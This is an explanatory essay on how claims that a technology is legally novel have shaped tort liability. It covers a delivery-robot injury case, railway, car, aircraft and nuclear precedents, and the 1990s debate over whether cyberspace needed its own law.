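# How claims of legal novelty have shaped liability for new technologies, from cyberspace to AI

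## What it means to say that no law covers a new technology

A claim of legal novelty is an assertion that a technology is new in a way that should change which law applies to it, or how that law applies. People have made such claims about railways, cars, aircraft, nuclear power, the internet, ride-hailing apps, crypto-assets and artificial intelligence. The strongest version is that the technology is in a legal vacuum, meaning that no existing law governs it. Milder versions are that existing law applies but fits the technology poorly. These claims usually have financial stakes, because when a technology hurts someone, the choice of law largely determines whether a firm, an insurer, the taxpayer or the injured person bears the cost.

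In the United States, that law is mostly tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes it as the rules for remedying harm caused by a person's wrongful or injurious actions. It is largely state law, and judges built most of it case by case, though legislatures have added statutes. A judge-made duty to take reasonable care isn't limited to particular machines, so nobody has to amend it when a new one appears. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan makes this point about AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that tort law governs a new development automatically, before any legislature or agency has acted.

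### A robot knocks someone down

Suppose a delivery robot on a sidewalk stops, reverses without warning and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a hip. A delivery company operates the robot and has an employee watching it over a video link. A separate manufacturer built the robot and wrote its navigation software.

The pedestrian's most obvious claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The pedestrian must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognizes. Duty is easy to prove because anyone who moves a heavy object among pedestrians owes them care. Injury is also easy to prove because courts readily compensate a broken hip, though they hesitate over purely financial losses. The dispute will be over breach and causation. The employee may have looked away, or the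 company may have assigned one person to supervise forty robots. The pedestrian must also show that the accident would not have happened without that carelessness, and that the link between the two is direct enough, which generally means that the harm was foreseeable. Harm to a person standing behind a reversing robot is clearly foreseeable. If the employee was careless, the company is liable under *respondeat superior*, which makes employers liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work.

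The pedestrian would bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer. Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. It is a form of strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The pedestrian need only show that the manufacturer was a commercial seller, that the robot was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can lie in the design, the manufacture or the accompanying information, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025). A rear sensor with a blind spot would count, as would a manual that failed to warn operators about reversing. Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, which are unusual and remain highly risky even when people take reasonable care. Delivering lunch with a robot that moves at walking pace is unlikely to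 qualify.

A very similar case reached an Arizona court. According to the complaint, a Starship Technologies robot reversed into Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, on September 22, 2023, and knocked her to the ground. Perez says she suffered a spinal fracture, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). She has sued Starship and an unnamed remote operator, who she alleges either failed to step in or steered the robot into her. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reports that she pleads negligence and strict product liability. A court may reject her allegations, but both legal theories would be familiar to a lawyer suing over a delivery van.

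The Arizona Legislature had also passed a law specifically for these machines, *Personal delivery devices* (2020), three years before the accident. Under *28-1223. Operator*, a business may run a delivery robot only if a human agent can monitor or physically control it, and the business counts as the operator for purposes of assessing compliance with traffic law. *§ 28-1224* (2026) requires the robot to yield to pedestrians, and *28-1228. Insurance* (2022) requires at least $100,000 of liability coverage. Perez's lawyers can use the traffic rules to help prove carelessness, but their negligence claim would exist without those rules.

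### Courts, legislatures and regulators

Liability can come from courts, legislatures or regulators. A court rules on one dispute, after the injury, and its reasoning guides later cases. A legislature writes general rules in advance and can create duties that no judge had recognized. A regulator writes detailed standards, investigates and penalizes, within powers that a legislature has granted. Its fines usually go to the government, so they don't pay the pedestrian's hospital bill.

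It is often unclear who should decide how the law applies to a new technology. In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), the law professors Crootof and Ard use the example of applying a speed limit to a driverless car. A court can extend the limit to the car but lacks a legislature's general power to write a better rule. The legislature lacks an agency's expertise, and the federal road safety agency is expert in roads but not necessarily in robots.

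Legislatures can also take liability away. They can do this through statutory immunity, a law that bars certain claims against certain defendants. Preemption, the displacement of state or local law by the law of a higher level of government, can have the same effect less visibly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, either because federal rules fill a whole field, such as nuclear safety, or because state law conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists where nobody can comply with both, or where the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose.

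If a federal agency let robot makers choose between a rear camera and a warning beeper to encourage variety, a maker that chose the camera could argue that a state jury may not hold it liable for omitting the beeper. A similar argument succeeded in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the Supreme Court held that federal car safety rules displaced state injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. The presumption that Congress does not mean to override the states' traditional powers weighs against such arguments, but the Court has applied it inconsistently. States also override city rules. The Arizona State Senate's *personal delivery devices*, a summary of the 2020 bill, lists a ban on local rules that would limit the hours or zones in which a robot operates.

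### Four different claims

The claim that the law does not cover delivery robots can mean at least four things, each with different consequences for the pedestrian with the broken hip. All four are easier to accept for someone who believes in technological exceptionalism, the view that a technology differs enough from earlier ones to need systematic changes in law.

**No law applies.** The delivery company says that it broke no rule because the traffic code mentions only vehicles and pedestrians, and its robot is neither. It may be right about the traffic code, since statutes that name particular things or acts do sometimes have gaps. Crootof and Ard point to American federal gun law, which regulates makers and sellers who deal in firearms and so misses a person who prints one at home for personal use. But a gap in one statute doesn't stop other law from applying. They observe that the inventor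 of the first "thingamabob" still commits a tort by battering someone with it. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, holds that older law usually applies to new circumstances without any confusion: nobody thinks that traffic rules lapse for cars with electric windows. If the company is right about the traffic code, the pedestrian loses a useful piece of evidence but keeps the negligence claim. It is therefore nearly impossible for no law at all to cover a physical injury. Claiming that none does can still help a defendant who persuades a victim or an official to believe it.

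**The law applies, but its categories fit badly.** This is a much better argument because it is often correct. Crootof and Ard borrow a colleague's classroom example in which a society has one set of rules for houses and another for boats, and then someone invents the houseboat. Lawyers can call this an overlap, because two sets of rules compete, or a gap, because a floating home is new. Calling it an overlap favors clarifying the old rules, while calling it a gap favors writing new ones.

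The robot, like the houseboat, could fit more than one legal category. Its chassis is plainly a product, but its navigation software arrives over the air and changes every month, so the manufacturer will call the software a service. If a court agrees, strict product liability won't apply to a software fault, and the pedestrian must prove carelessness, which may be hard. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes an implicit "liability wall" around software, partly because software is intangible and partly because lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a developer owes. The problem grows if the robot uses AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* reports that many tort scholars think negligence or a defect will ordinarily be infeasible to prove because AI decisions are opaque. A defendant can cite that difficulty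 as a reason the claim fails, while a reformer can cite it as a reason to impose strict liability.

**A new danger needs a new duty.** This argument helps victims, and regulators who want authority over the danger. Arizona's requirement of a human monitor is one such duty. Ramakrishnan proposes another for foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots. If such a model plainly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. If the same rule applied to robots, the unexplained reversal would be enough to get the pedestrian a trial. People have also cited novelty to argue for new agencies, as the law professor Ryan Calo did in 2014 when he proposed a federal robotics commission.

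Victims who argue that the law needs a new duty take a risk, because the manufacturer can reply that the old law must not have contained that duty and that the old law governs accidents that have already happened. Ramakrishnan avoids this risk by treating the change as a development of ordinary negligence, which already applies.

**Some people who say that no law covers a new technology mean that its industry needs protection from ordinary duties.** Asking for immunity concedes that existing law applies, because immunity is useful only to someone who could otherwise be held liable. *Removing Torts* (Grey 2025) collects American examples: Congress has protected airlines from liability arising from the September 11 attacks, gun makers from claims over violent crime, and social media platforms from claims over what other people post. Some protections respond to an emergency, while others are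 meant to help a new industry grow. Some scholars argue that unmanageable uncertainty about liability holds back useful products. A robot company could argue that its machines replace vans, which are far more dangerous, and that lawsuits will keep the vans on the road. But van operators also face negligence claims, which weakens the argument.

Immunity ends the pedestrian's case regardless of what the robot did. Some immunities come with another way to compensate injured people. Workers' compensation pays injured employees while barring most suits against employers, and the federal program for injuries from pandemic countermeasures pays for medical costs and lost income but not for pain and suffering. Most of the immunities that Grey examines do not include such a scheme. Grey proposes a presumption against immunity, which a government could overcome only with findings about the public interest,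 the likelihood of successful suits, and the effect on deterrence and compensation. Without that presumption, Grey warns, protection may go to the industry with the most lobbying power.

### What the argument is worth

A firm need not win any of these arguments to profit from them. Its liability exposure is what it can expect to pay for harm, given the chance of being sued, the chance of losing, the size of awards, legal costs and delay. For a single injury, a simple version is:

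exposure = s × [ w × A ÷ (1 + r)^t + C ]

Here *s* is the chance that the victim sues, *w* the chance that a victim who sues wins, *A* the award, *t* the years until payment, *r* the annual return the firm can earn on its money, and *C* the cost of defending the case, which the firm pays up front.

Delay lowers what liability costs a firm, even if the firm eventually pays the full award. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a $10 million award payable in ten years has a present value of 10 ÷ 1.07^10, or about $5.1 million. Courts sometimes add interest, which offsets part of the firm's gain. The victim has medical bills now and may discount future money at a higher rate. At 15%, the same award is worth about $2.5 million to the victim, so both sides would be better off settling for $3 million today than waiting.

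Invented figures show how the terms combine. Suppose the chance of a suit is 50%, the chance of losing is 60%, the award is $10 million and the defense costs are $500,000. With immediate payment, the exposure is $3.25 million. A ten-year delay reduces it to about $1.8 million. Suppose claims that the law is unsettled also discourage some victims from suing and weaken the cases of others, cutting the chance of a suit to 30% and the chance of losing to 40%, while the extra legal argument doubles the defense costs. Exposure then falls to about $0.9 million.

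A claim of novelty can move these numbers by four routes.

A claim of legal novelty can affect liability through the category a court chooses. If a pedestrian sues a robot's manufacturer, the manufacturer may file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start because the facts alleged, even if true, give no legal claim. If the judge agrees that navigation software is not a product, the strict liability claim ends before the pedestrian's lawyers can demand the robot's logs. If the judge disagrees, the manufacturer is more likely to lose, and settling costs more.

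A legislature can make larger changes to liability with a single vote. Immunity reduces a defendant's chance of losing to nearly zero on the claims it covers, a cap on damages limits the award, and a new duty increases the risk of liability.

A regulator may also decide to wait. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, recalls that in the mid-1990s United States, calls for a wait-and-see approach to technologically enabled harms were more common than calls for early rules. Officials may wait because they accept the pacing problem, the thesis that law inevitably falls behind technological change, though Crootof and Ard consider such lags the exception. Waiting leaves private lawsuits available, but it shifts the work of changing the rules onto the people who get hurt. Crootof and Ard stress that the size, concentration and political power of each side then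 affect whether anyone corrects an early mistake. For example, a handful of robot companies know what they could lose from a new rule, while the pedestrians who will be injured next year don't yet know that they have a stake in it.

The last route runs through the decisions of victims, lawyers and insurers. It leaves the least trace, because a claim that nobody brings produces no ruling. After the Arizona accident, a Starship employee asked the police for the injured woman's details so that he could offer insurance information and "promo codes", according to the police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered 'Promo Codes' to Apologize*. Some people would not have pursued a claim after that. American injury lawyers commonly work for a share of the award, so they make much the same calculation as the firm and may turn away a client whose case needs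 costly experts and an untested theory. Insurers price risks from past claims, and a new machine has few, so they may charge more or exclude the risk. They may also settle early to avoid a precedent.

The same sum determines how much a firm will spend on safety. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer whom KYMA interviewed about the Perez suit, argued that companies fix their products when they expect to lose a lot of money otherwise. Suppose a better rear sensor would prevent the accident and costs $2 million to fit across the fleet. A company that considers only its expected liability will buy the sensor if that liability is $3.25 million but not if it is $0.9 million.

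## Railways, cars, aircraft and nuclear power

Long before delivery robots existed, courts and legislatures had to decide who pays for accidents involving trains, cars, aircraft and nuclear reactors. The novelty of these technologies led them to expand liability in some cases and limit it in others. Massachusetts judges stopped injured railroad workers from suing their employer, while New York judges later made car makers liable to people they had never dealt with. State legislatures made aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, and Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident.

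### The engineer and the switchman

Nicholas Farwell drove trains on the Boston and Worcester railroad for two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. On October 30, 1837, his train ran off the track at a switch that another employee, Whitcomb, had allegedly left in the wrong position. A wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. He sued the railroad, and both sides assumed that Whitcomb had been careless so that the court could rule on the law.

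A bystander who lost a hand that way could have held the railroad liable under *respondeat superior*. In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation*, the state's chief justice, Shaw (1842), held that Farwell, an employee, could not. Shaw reasoned that the rule protects strangers, whereas a contract governs what an employer owes an employee. Farwell's contract contained no promise to compensate him for a colleague's mistakes, and Shaw declined to imply one. He wrote that people who take a job accept its ordinary risks, and that the law presumes their wages include pay for those risks. He also thought the result would make railroads safer, because workers could watch one another, report carelessness and quit if the company ignored their reports.

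This became the fellow-servant rule, under which an employee could not recover from an employer for an injury caused by a coworker's negligence. Farwell's lawyers objected that an engineer cannot supervise a switchman far down the line. Shaw replied that no court could draw a workable boundary between departments, since two blacksmiths at neighboring fires may work independently while ropemakers hundreds of feet apart may be working on the same rope. He added that the rule rested on the contract, not on the worker's ability to watch his colleagues. He thereby defended the rule but gave up much of the argument that it improved safety. Shaw also suggested that if one company had owned the track and another the trains, Farwell could probably have sued the track company for the same injury.

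Shaw treated the lawsuit, rather than the railroad, as new. He called it "an action of new impression" and counted the lack of any earlier successful claim as an argument against Farwell, though not a decisive one. He said nothing about the power of steam, and the rule under which the railroad won applied equally to a blacksmith's shop.

He also warned against extending the ruling hastily, and left open whether a railroad would be liable for a defective engine. Ten years later Dewey, in *Gillshannon v. Stony Brook Railroad*, treated the bar on workers' claims as settled law. Almost every state adopted it. Some repealed it by statute within decades, and Congress abolished it for railroad workers in 1908. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states passed workers' compensation laws, which gave injured employees limited benefits without proof of fault. Until those reforms, workers and their families bore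 much of the cost of accidents caused by a colleague's carelessness.

### Did judges subsidize the railroads?

The fellow-servant rule was part of a larger change. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that steam locomotives and other industrial machines led American courts to replace strict liability with negligence. On this account, people who accidentally injured others around 1820 generally had to pay however careful they had been, although few victims sued. By 1870 a victim had to prove carelessness, and still lost if he had been slightly careless himself or had knowingly accepted the danger.

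Gifford explains such changes with four variables: how often a technology injures people, how badly, how hard claims are to prove, and how useful the technology is. Locomotives hit people much harder than horses and carts did. By the 1890s railroad accidents were killing about 6,000 Americans a year and injuring 40,000. Strict liability for injuries on that scale would have discouraged investment in an industry that most of the public wanted to grow, so judges moved to a standard that cost railroads less.

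Historians disagree about whether those judges meant to help industry. Morton Horwitz calls the change a subsidy. States had openly supported canals in the 1820s and 1830s, but cash for railroads would have required higher taxes and a public fight, whereas few voters would notice a change in tort doctrine. Lawrence Friedman sees a consensus, shared by farmers and merchants, that railroads were good for the country, rather than a conspiracy. Gary Schwartz rejects the subsidy thesis. In decisions from New Hampshire and California, he found signs of negligence law before 1830 and found that later courts applied it generously to people suing railroads. Gifford objects that this sample omits New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, where much of the industry was.

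Richard Posner surveyed opinions from 1875 to 1905 and found no systematic bias toward industrial growth. His survey can't settle the matter, because it begins after the change that Horwitz describes. Other historians stress ideas. John Fabian Witt, for example, attributes the negligence standard to the liberal belief that the state should not take money from someone who has done nothing wrong. Gifford answers that industrialization helped to produce that liberalism. He may be right, but if every rival cause counts as a product of industrialization, it is hard to imagine evidence against the thesis.

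The leading Massachusetts negligence case, *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), also fits poorly with a theory about locomotives, because it concerned a man who hit a bystander in the eye while separating two fighting dogs with a stick. The evidence better supports the view that judges knew what was at stake for railroads and sometimes said so. In 1853 the Tennessee Supreme Court wrote that it wanted perfect safety for passengers, but also rules that would not deter people from investing in railroads. It then ruled for the passenger. None of this shows that judges decided old law failed to cover trains.

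### Cars in Georgia and New York

In September 1905 a 19-year-old named Percy Pybus drove a car into a group of children playing on an Atlanta street and killed Branch Lewis Jr. The boy's mother sued the car's owner and the two men who ran the garage where he kept it. Her lawyers argued that Pybus had been the defendants' agent, and that a car was so dangerous that the law should treat its keepers like the owners of ferocious animals.

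In *Lewis v. Amorous*, Powell (1907) rejected both arguments, and his court upheld the dismissal of the case. He held that letting someone take a car does not make that person the owner's agent. He also reasoned that cars are usually harmless until someone drives them, so the danger lay in "the ferocity of those who drive them". Powell added that few Georgia judges could afford a car, but that some had ridden in one and knew how often it failed to move at all.

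The victim's side wanted special treatment for the car and tried to get it by borrowing an old category. Powell accepted that cars were dangerous in motion and that Georgia, unlike many states, had not yet regulated them, but he wrote that courts would apply the common law until the legislature acted. Pybus had already been convicted of involuntary manslaughter and would have been liable if the mother had sued him. Existing law therefore fully covered the killing, but it gave her a claim only against a teenager, not against a car owner or a business.

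In the New York case, Donald MacPherson was traveling in his Buick at about eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. The car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not inspected it. Its main defense was that MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer. Under the doctrine of privity, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its immediate buyer. An English precedent, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), had denied compensation to a man hurt when a mail coach broke down.

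In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care even though it had sold the car to a dealer. A manufacturer must make a product carefully if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when made carelessly, and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it. Buick had designed the car to go fifty miles an hour, but on its argument it had to protect only the dealer, the one person who was almost certain not to drive it. Cardozo wrote that "precedents drawn from the days of travel by stage coach" did not suit modern travel.

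The decision was less of a break with the past than that line suggests. Cardozo took his principle from an older New York case about mislabeled poison, which later judges had already extended to a scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. He said the principle stayed the same while the things it applied to changed. The chief judge, dissenting, thought the ruling went further than any the court had approved. But it was still a negligence ruling, and Buick lost because a reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood. Goldberg and Zipursky's *The Myths of MacPherson* rejects the common view that Cardozo had adopted an early form of strict product liability. Strict product liability came later, in the 1960s.

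The two car cases conflict less than they appear to. Both judges thought a moving car was dangerous. The Georgia defendants were not liable for somebody else's recklessness, while Buick was liable for its own failure to inspect.

*Hands Off the Wheel* (Pearl, 2020) argues that cost, convenience and taste mattered more than law in determining whether Americans bought cars. If so, neither ruling had much effect on that choice. Mobs attacked cars in New York City at least thirteen times in 1904, yet by 1912 the city had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages. By 1907 the industry was asking Congress for a federal licensing and registration law, hoping to preempt the states' varied rules rather than to gain immunity.

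For people hit by cars, the driver's insurance often mattered more than legal doctrine. In 1929, 27% of American cars had liability insurance. A Columbia University committee reported in 1932 that 79% of people permanently disabled in accidents with uninsured drivers received nothing, compared with 4% of those in accidents with insured drivers, according to figures that Gifford collects. By 1935, 29 jurisdictions had passed laws requiring owners to buy insurance or show that they could pay claims.

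### Strict liability for falling aircraft

In the 1920s many American lawmakers thought strict liability was justified for harm caused by falling airplanes, because people at home could do nothing to avoid it and gained nothing from the flight. In 1922 the commissioners who draft model statutes for the states issued the Uniform State Law for Aeronautics. It made an aircraft's owner liable for injury or damage on the ground even if no one had been careless, unless the victim's own negligence had contributed. Around twenty states enacted it.

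In 1938 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the common law, took a similar position. It classed aviation as "ultrahazardous" at that stage of its development, because even a well-built and carefully flown plane might crash. Novelty widened liability in this case, since aircraft owners faced a stricter rule than car owners because nobody yet knew how to fly reliably.

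That kind of argument gets weaker as the technology improves. The commissioners withdrew their model law in 1943, and most states eventually returned to negligence. In *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft* (1987), the Washington Supreme Court refused to impose strict liability on the owner and pilot of a plane that had crashed onto a man's property in Seattle. The court regarded flying as an ordinary activity by then, and found that only a handful of states still imposed strict liability for ground damage.

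The retreat from strict liability was incomplete. The American Law Institute kept it for ground damage in its revised summary of 1977, with good reason, because better safety makes crashes rarer but doesn't help the person underneath avoid one. Still, the move to negligence may hurt victims less than it seems to, because courts can let a jury infer carelessness from the crash itself.

### A ceiling on nuclear liability

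After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the companies had trouble getting insurance because insurers had no record of reactor accidents from which to set a price. Insurers pooled their resources and offered about $60 million of cover per plant, but refused to go higher. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage. Companies told Congress that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but that they would leave the field unless it limited their liability. They feared being held liable under ordinary tort law, and did not claim that reactors fell outside existing law.

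Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of September 2, 1957. A plant's operator had to buy the $60 million of private insurance, and the federal government promised to pay the next $500 million of damages. The act capped liability at the combined $560 million, which was 8% of the damage in the worst-case estimate. Victims would have to ask Congress for anything more.

Congress amended the law in 1966 so that, after a severe release of radiation, operators would have to waive most of their legal defenses and victims would not have to prove carelessness. In 1975 it created an industry pool, which gradually replaced the government's promise to pay. Owners pay nothing in advance, but if damages exceed the private insurance at one plant, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute.

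People living near reactors that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the ceiling, and a federal district court struck it down in 1977. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), holding that a ceiling was a rational way to encourage private nuclear power. It also found that a guaranteed fund, together with Congress's commitment to act after a disaster, was a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit that might bankrupt the operator and leave victims unpaid. The Court allowed the neighbors to sue because it accepted a finding that the plants would probably not be built without the Act. That finding is unusually direct evidence that a liability limit affected whether companies built reactors.

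The current limits depend on a reactor's size. The 2025 figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Source of money | 1957 | Large reactors, 2025 | Reactors under 100 megawatts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $500 million per site | $4.5 million to $74 million |
| Industry pool | None | About $15.8 billion, with surcharge | None |
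| Federal government | Next $500 million | Only if Congress votes to pay | The rest, up to the limit |
| Limit on liability | $560 million | About $16.3 billion | $560 million |

The pool for large reactors consists of $158 million from each of 95 reactors plus a possible 5% surcharge. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. This delay would make the money worth less to victims.

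No American accident has come near the ceiling. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 produced the most claims. Insurers had $140 million available and quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Supporters of the Act can fairly cite the early payments, but private insurance covered this accident, so it doesn't show how victims would fare if damage exceeded the ceiling. The 2011 three-reactor disaster at Fukushima, Japan, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

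Critics call the Act a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. Congress originally authorized the program for ten years but has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it extended through 2065 the government's authority to cover newly licensed reactors. A temporary liability shield for another young industry, such as AI, could also outlast its original term.

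Small reactors have also revived the novelty argument. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Because each reactor is below 100 megawatts, a single insurance policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant, and liability would be capped at $560 million. Congress set that limit in 1957, and inflation has since reduced its value to less than a tenth of what it was. Investors still worry about liability outside the scheme. In July 2026 Japanese lenders' fear of liability for a meltdown was holding up a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026). American officials had assured the lenders that they would owe nothing, but had not put this in writing.

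### Five patterns in early cases

Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, uses cars, airplanes, broadcasting and Tasers to describe five recurring themes in how tort law treats innovations. Some of these themes also apply to railroads and nuclear reactors.

The earliest cases involving a technology may be untypical yet produce rules that last. In *Farwell*, Shaw assumed a workforce whose members could watch one another, and courts went on applying his rule to railroads with thousands of scattered employees. The $560 million limit on nuclear liability is a legislative example of the same pattern. Aircraft are the exception, since most states abandoned the early rule of strict liability for ground damage.

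Graham also warns that judges may rely on analogies of form, which become less useful over time. A stagecoach and a car both carry people on wheels, but Buick was selling fast machines through dealers to strangers. Cardozo's coffee urn was a better comparison, despite looking nothing like a car, because both become dangerous to their users when the maker is careless.

Courts may find it hard to separate a technology's unreasonable risks from its expected benefits. The Tennessee judges who wanted both perfect safety and investment in railroads struggled to do so, as did Congress in 1957. The early aircraft rule avoided the problem by making owners pay for ground damage whether or not the flight had been worth the risk.

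According to Graham, early adopters have a harder time recovering damages than people injured after a technology becomes mainstream. MacPherson won in 1916, when cars were already common. Early air passengers generally had to prove negligence, while many states imposed strict liability for harm to people on the ground. Farwell was an employee, not a customer, but he lost because the court reasoned that he had known the danger and chosen it, and the same reasoning works against early adopters. The pattern hardly applies to reactors, because customers face no special risk from using the electricity.

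The last theme is that uncertainty among victims and their lawyers can keep claims scarce for years. Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White, whose work Gifford discusses, found that injury claims surged one or two decades after railroads and streetcars had become the main forms of urban transportation. To explain the delay, they emphasize a rule of evidence rather than uncertainty. Until states began changing the rule in 1848, injured people could not testify in their own lawsuits, and often nobody else could describe the accident. Many courts had also prohibited lawyers from working for a share of the award, so a victim with a good claim under existing law might have had neither a witness nor a lawyer.

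## The 1990s dispute over whether cyberspace needed its own law

A train or a car hurts people at a place that everyone can identify, so the early cases rarely depended on whose law applied. The internet made that question harder. By the mid-1990s, someone in Minnesota could lose money to a website in the Cayman Islands, and a group of American writers and lawyers argued that no national government had the power or the right to regulate such a transaction. Their claim of legal novelty was much broader than that of the railroads or Buick, and they generally made it in essays and law reviews rather than in court.

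Hughes (2003), in *The Internet and the Persistence of Law*, sorts the positions into three accounts. In the "no-law" account, traditional law can't work on the internet. In the "separate jurisdiction" account, the internet needs law but should make its own. In the "translation" account, courts and legislatures adapt familiar rules to strike roughly the same balance of interests online as elsewhere. Under the no-law account, the investor in Minnesota has no legal remedy. A separate jurisdiction would send her to the people who run the online service, or to a tribunal they had set up. Under translation, she can sue for fraud, though she may first have to argue about which court can hear the case and whose law applies.

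### Barlow's declaration

On February 8, 1996, President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet. John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead and a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote a response in Davos the same day. He emailed it with a complaint that swearing online could now cost someone $250,000.

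In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty online. He argued that they had no right to rule there, because the people online had never consented, and no means of doing so, because physical force doesn't work on identities without bodies. He wrote that legal concepts of property, expression and identity depend on matter, and "There is no matter here." He said the online community would identify and deal with any real wrongs itself.

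Barlow's closing lines undermine this argument. He wrote that people online would continue to consent to government rule over their bodies, and a court needs little more than that to jail a fraudster or seize a libeler's house, neither of which requires any power over cyberspace. Barlow also accused Congress of repudiating the American Constitution, even though he denied that American law applied. The constitutional argument was the one that succeeded. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions under the First Amendment, so internet users escaped the law because a national court enforced their ordinary rights.

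The declaration fits the no-law account best, although its author expected a social contract to emerge online. He was trying to stop censorship and did not explain how someone cheated online would get their money back.

### The case for a separate jurisdiction

Two American lawyers, Johnson and Post (1996), turned the same intuition into a legal argument in *Law And Borders*. The paper begins with four reasons why geographical borders make sense for law. A government can enforce its rules inside its borders because it controls the people and property there. The effects of an act fall mostly nearby, so a sign for Jones' Restaurant in Rio de Janeiro takes no customers from a Jones' Restaurant in Oslo. The people a law affects mostly live under the government that made it, so that government can claim some consent from them. Borders also give travelers notice that the rules are about to change.

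They argue that the internet breaks all of these links:

- **Effects.** A website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium or Belize does, because people in Brazil can open all three equally easily. No country therefore has a special claim to regulate the site, and no local population has a special claim to have consented to its rules.
- **Notice.** Users generally don't know where a server is. A machine with a British ".uk" address may be in another country, so nobody sees a border on the way in.
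- **Power.** The volume of electronic traffic is too great for officials to police. American customs officers had already given up asking people to declare the value of material sent by modem. Users could also disguise their location to get around a local ban.

Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over foreign gambling sites because residents of the state could open them. Johnson and Post also warn that the same reasoning would let Singapore and Iraq regulate American companies, and that every website would have to obey every country's laws at once.

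They propose moving the border to the screens and passwords that people pass through to get online, and treating what lies beyond as a distinct place with its own rules. The operators and users of online services would write those rules and enforce them by banishing offenders. The model is the law merchant, a body of rules that medieval traders developed for deals that local lords neither understood nor controlled. National courts would defer to online rules out of comity, the restraint that courts show toward the laws of other nations.

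This plan would have left injured people to bear more of their losses. Johnson and Post asked whether Minnesota could prohibit a Ponzi scheme on a web page in the Cayman Islands, and answered "clearly no". They expected online communities to ban fraud for their own protection. Banning a fraudster from a service, however, does not repay the investor. They also suggested that the law should treat an online libel as published only "on the Net", where the rules might require some victims to post a reply instead of collecting damages.

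Under the proposal, national law should not defer to online rules that seriously harmed the vital interests of people who never went online. This exception would cover many victims, including an author whose book someone uploads and a shopkeeper defamed by strangers in a chat room. It also leaves open who decides whether an interest is vital. If a national court decides, the separate jurisdiction exists only with that court's permission.

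### Goldsmith and the ordinary rules for cross-border disputes

Goldsmith (1998) argues in *Against Cyberanarchy* that people online deal with people in other territories, or harm them, just as they might by mail or telephone, and that their transactions do not happen in a separate place. Courts already had rules for such disputes, called conflict of laws, which determine which court may hear a case and whose law applies.

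He argued that the separatists were relying on a nineteenth-century version of those rules, in which every event happened in one place and had one governing law. Courts had abandoned that approach by the middle of the twentieth century. A state can now usually regulate conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects at home, even if other states can regulate it too. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), for example, London reinsurers had agreed not to sell certain kinds of cover to American insurers. Their agreement was legal in England, but the Supreme Court held that American antitrust law applied because it had effects in the United States.

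The warning about Singapore and Iraq is mistaken because a country can claim to regulate people it can't enforce its laws against. Goldsmith observes that the island of Tobago could pass a law binding the whole world. To enforce it, Tobago would need a defendant who was present or had assets there, a foreign court willing to carry out its judgment, or a foreign government willing to extradite someone. Most countries therefore can't enforce their laws against most people who put up a website.

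His answer to a Cayman Islands Ponzi scheme, whose operator is protected by the same limits, is to regulate people and equipment at home. A government can penalize local users, require internet providers to block material, or make credit card companies refuse payments. Such measures don't stop everyone, but they can reduce an activity by making it harder or riskier. Governments also have more reason to act when an activity becomes common. American officials had rarely enforced the laws against betting by telephone because few people did it, but they became more serious about gambling when the internet made it easy.

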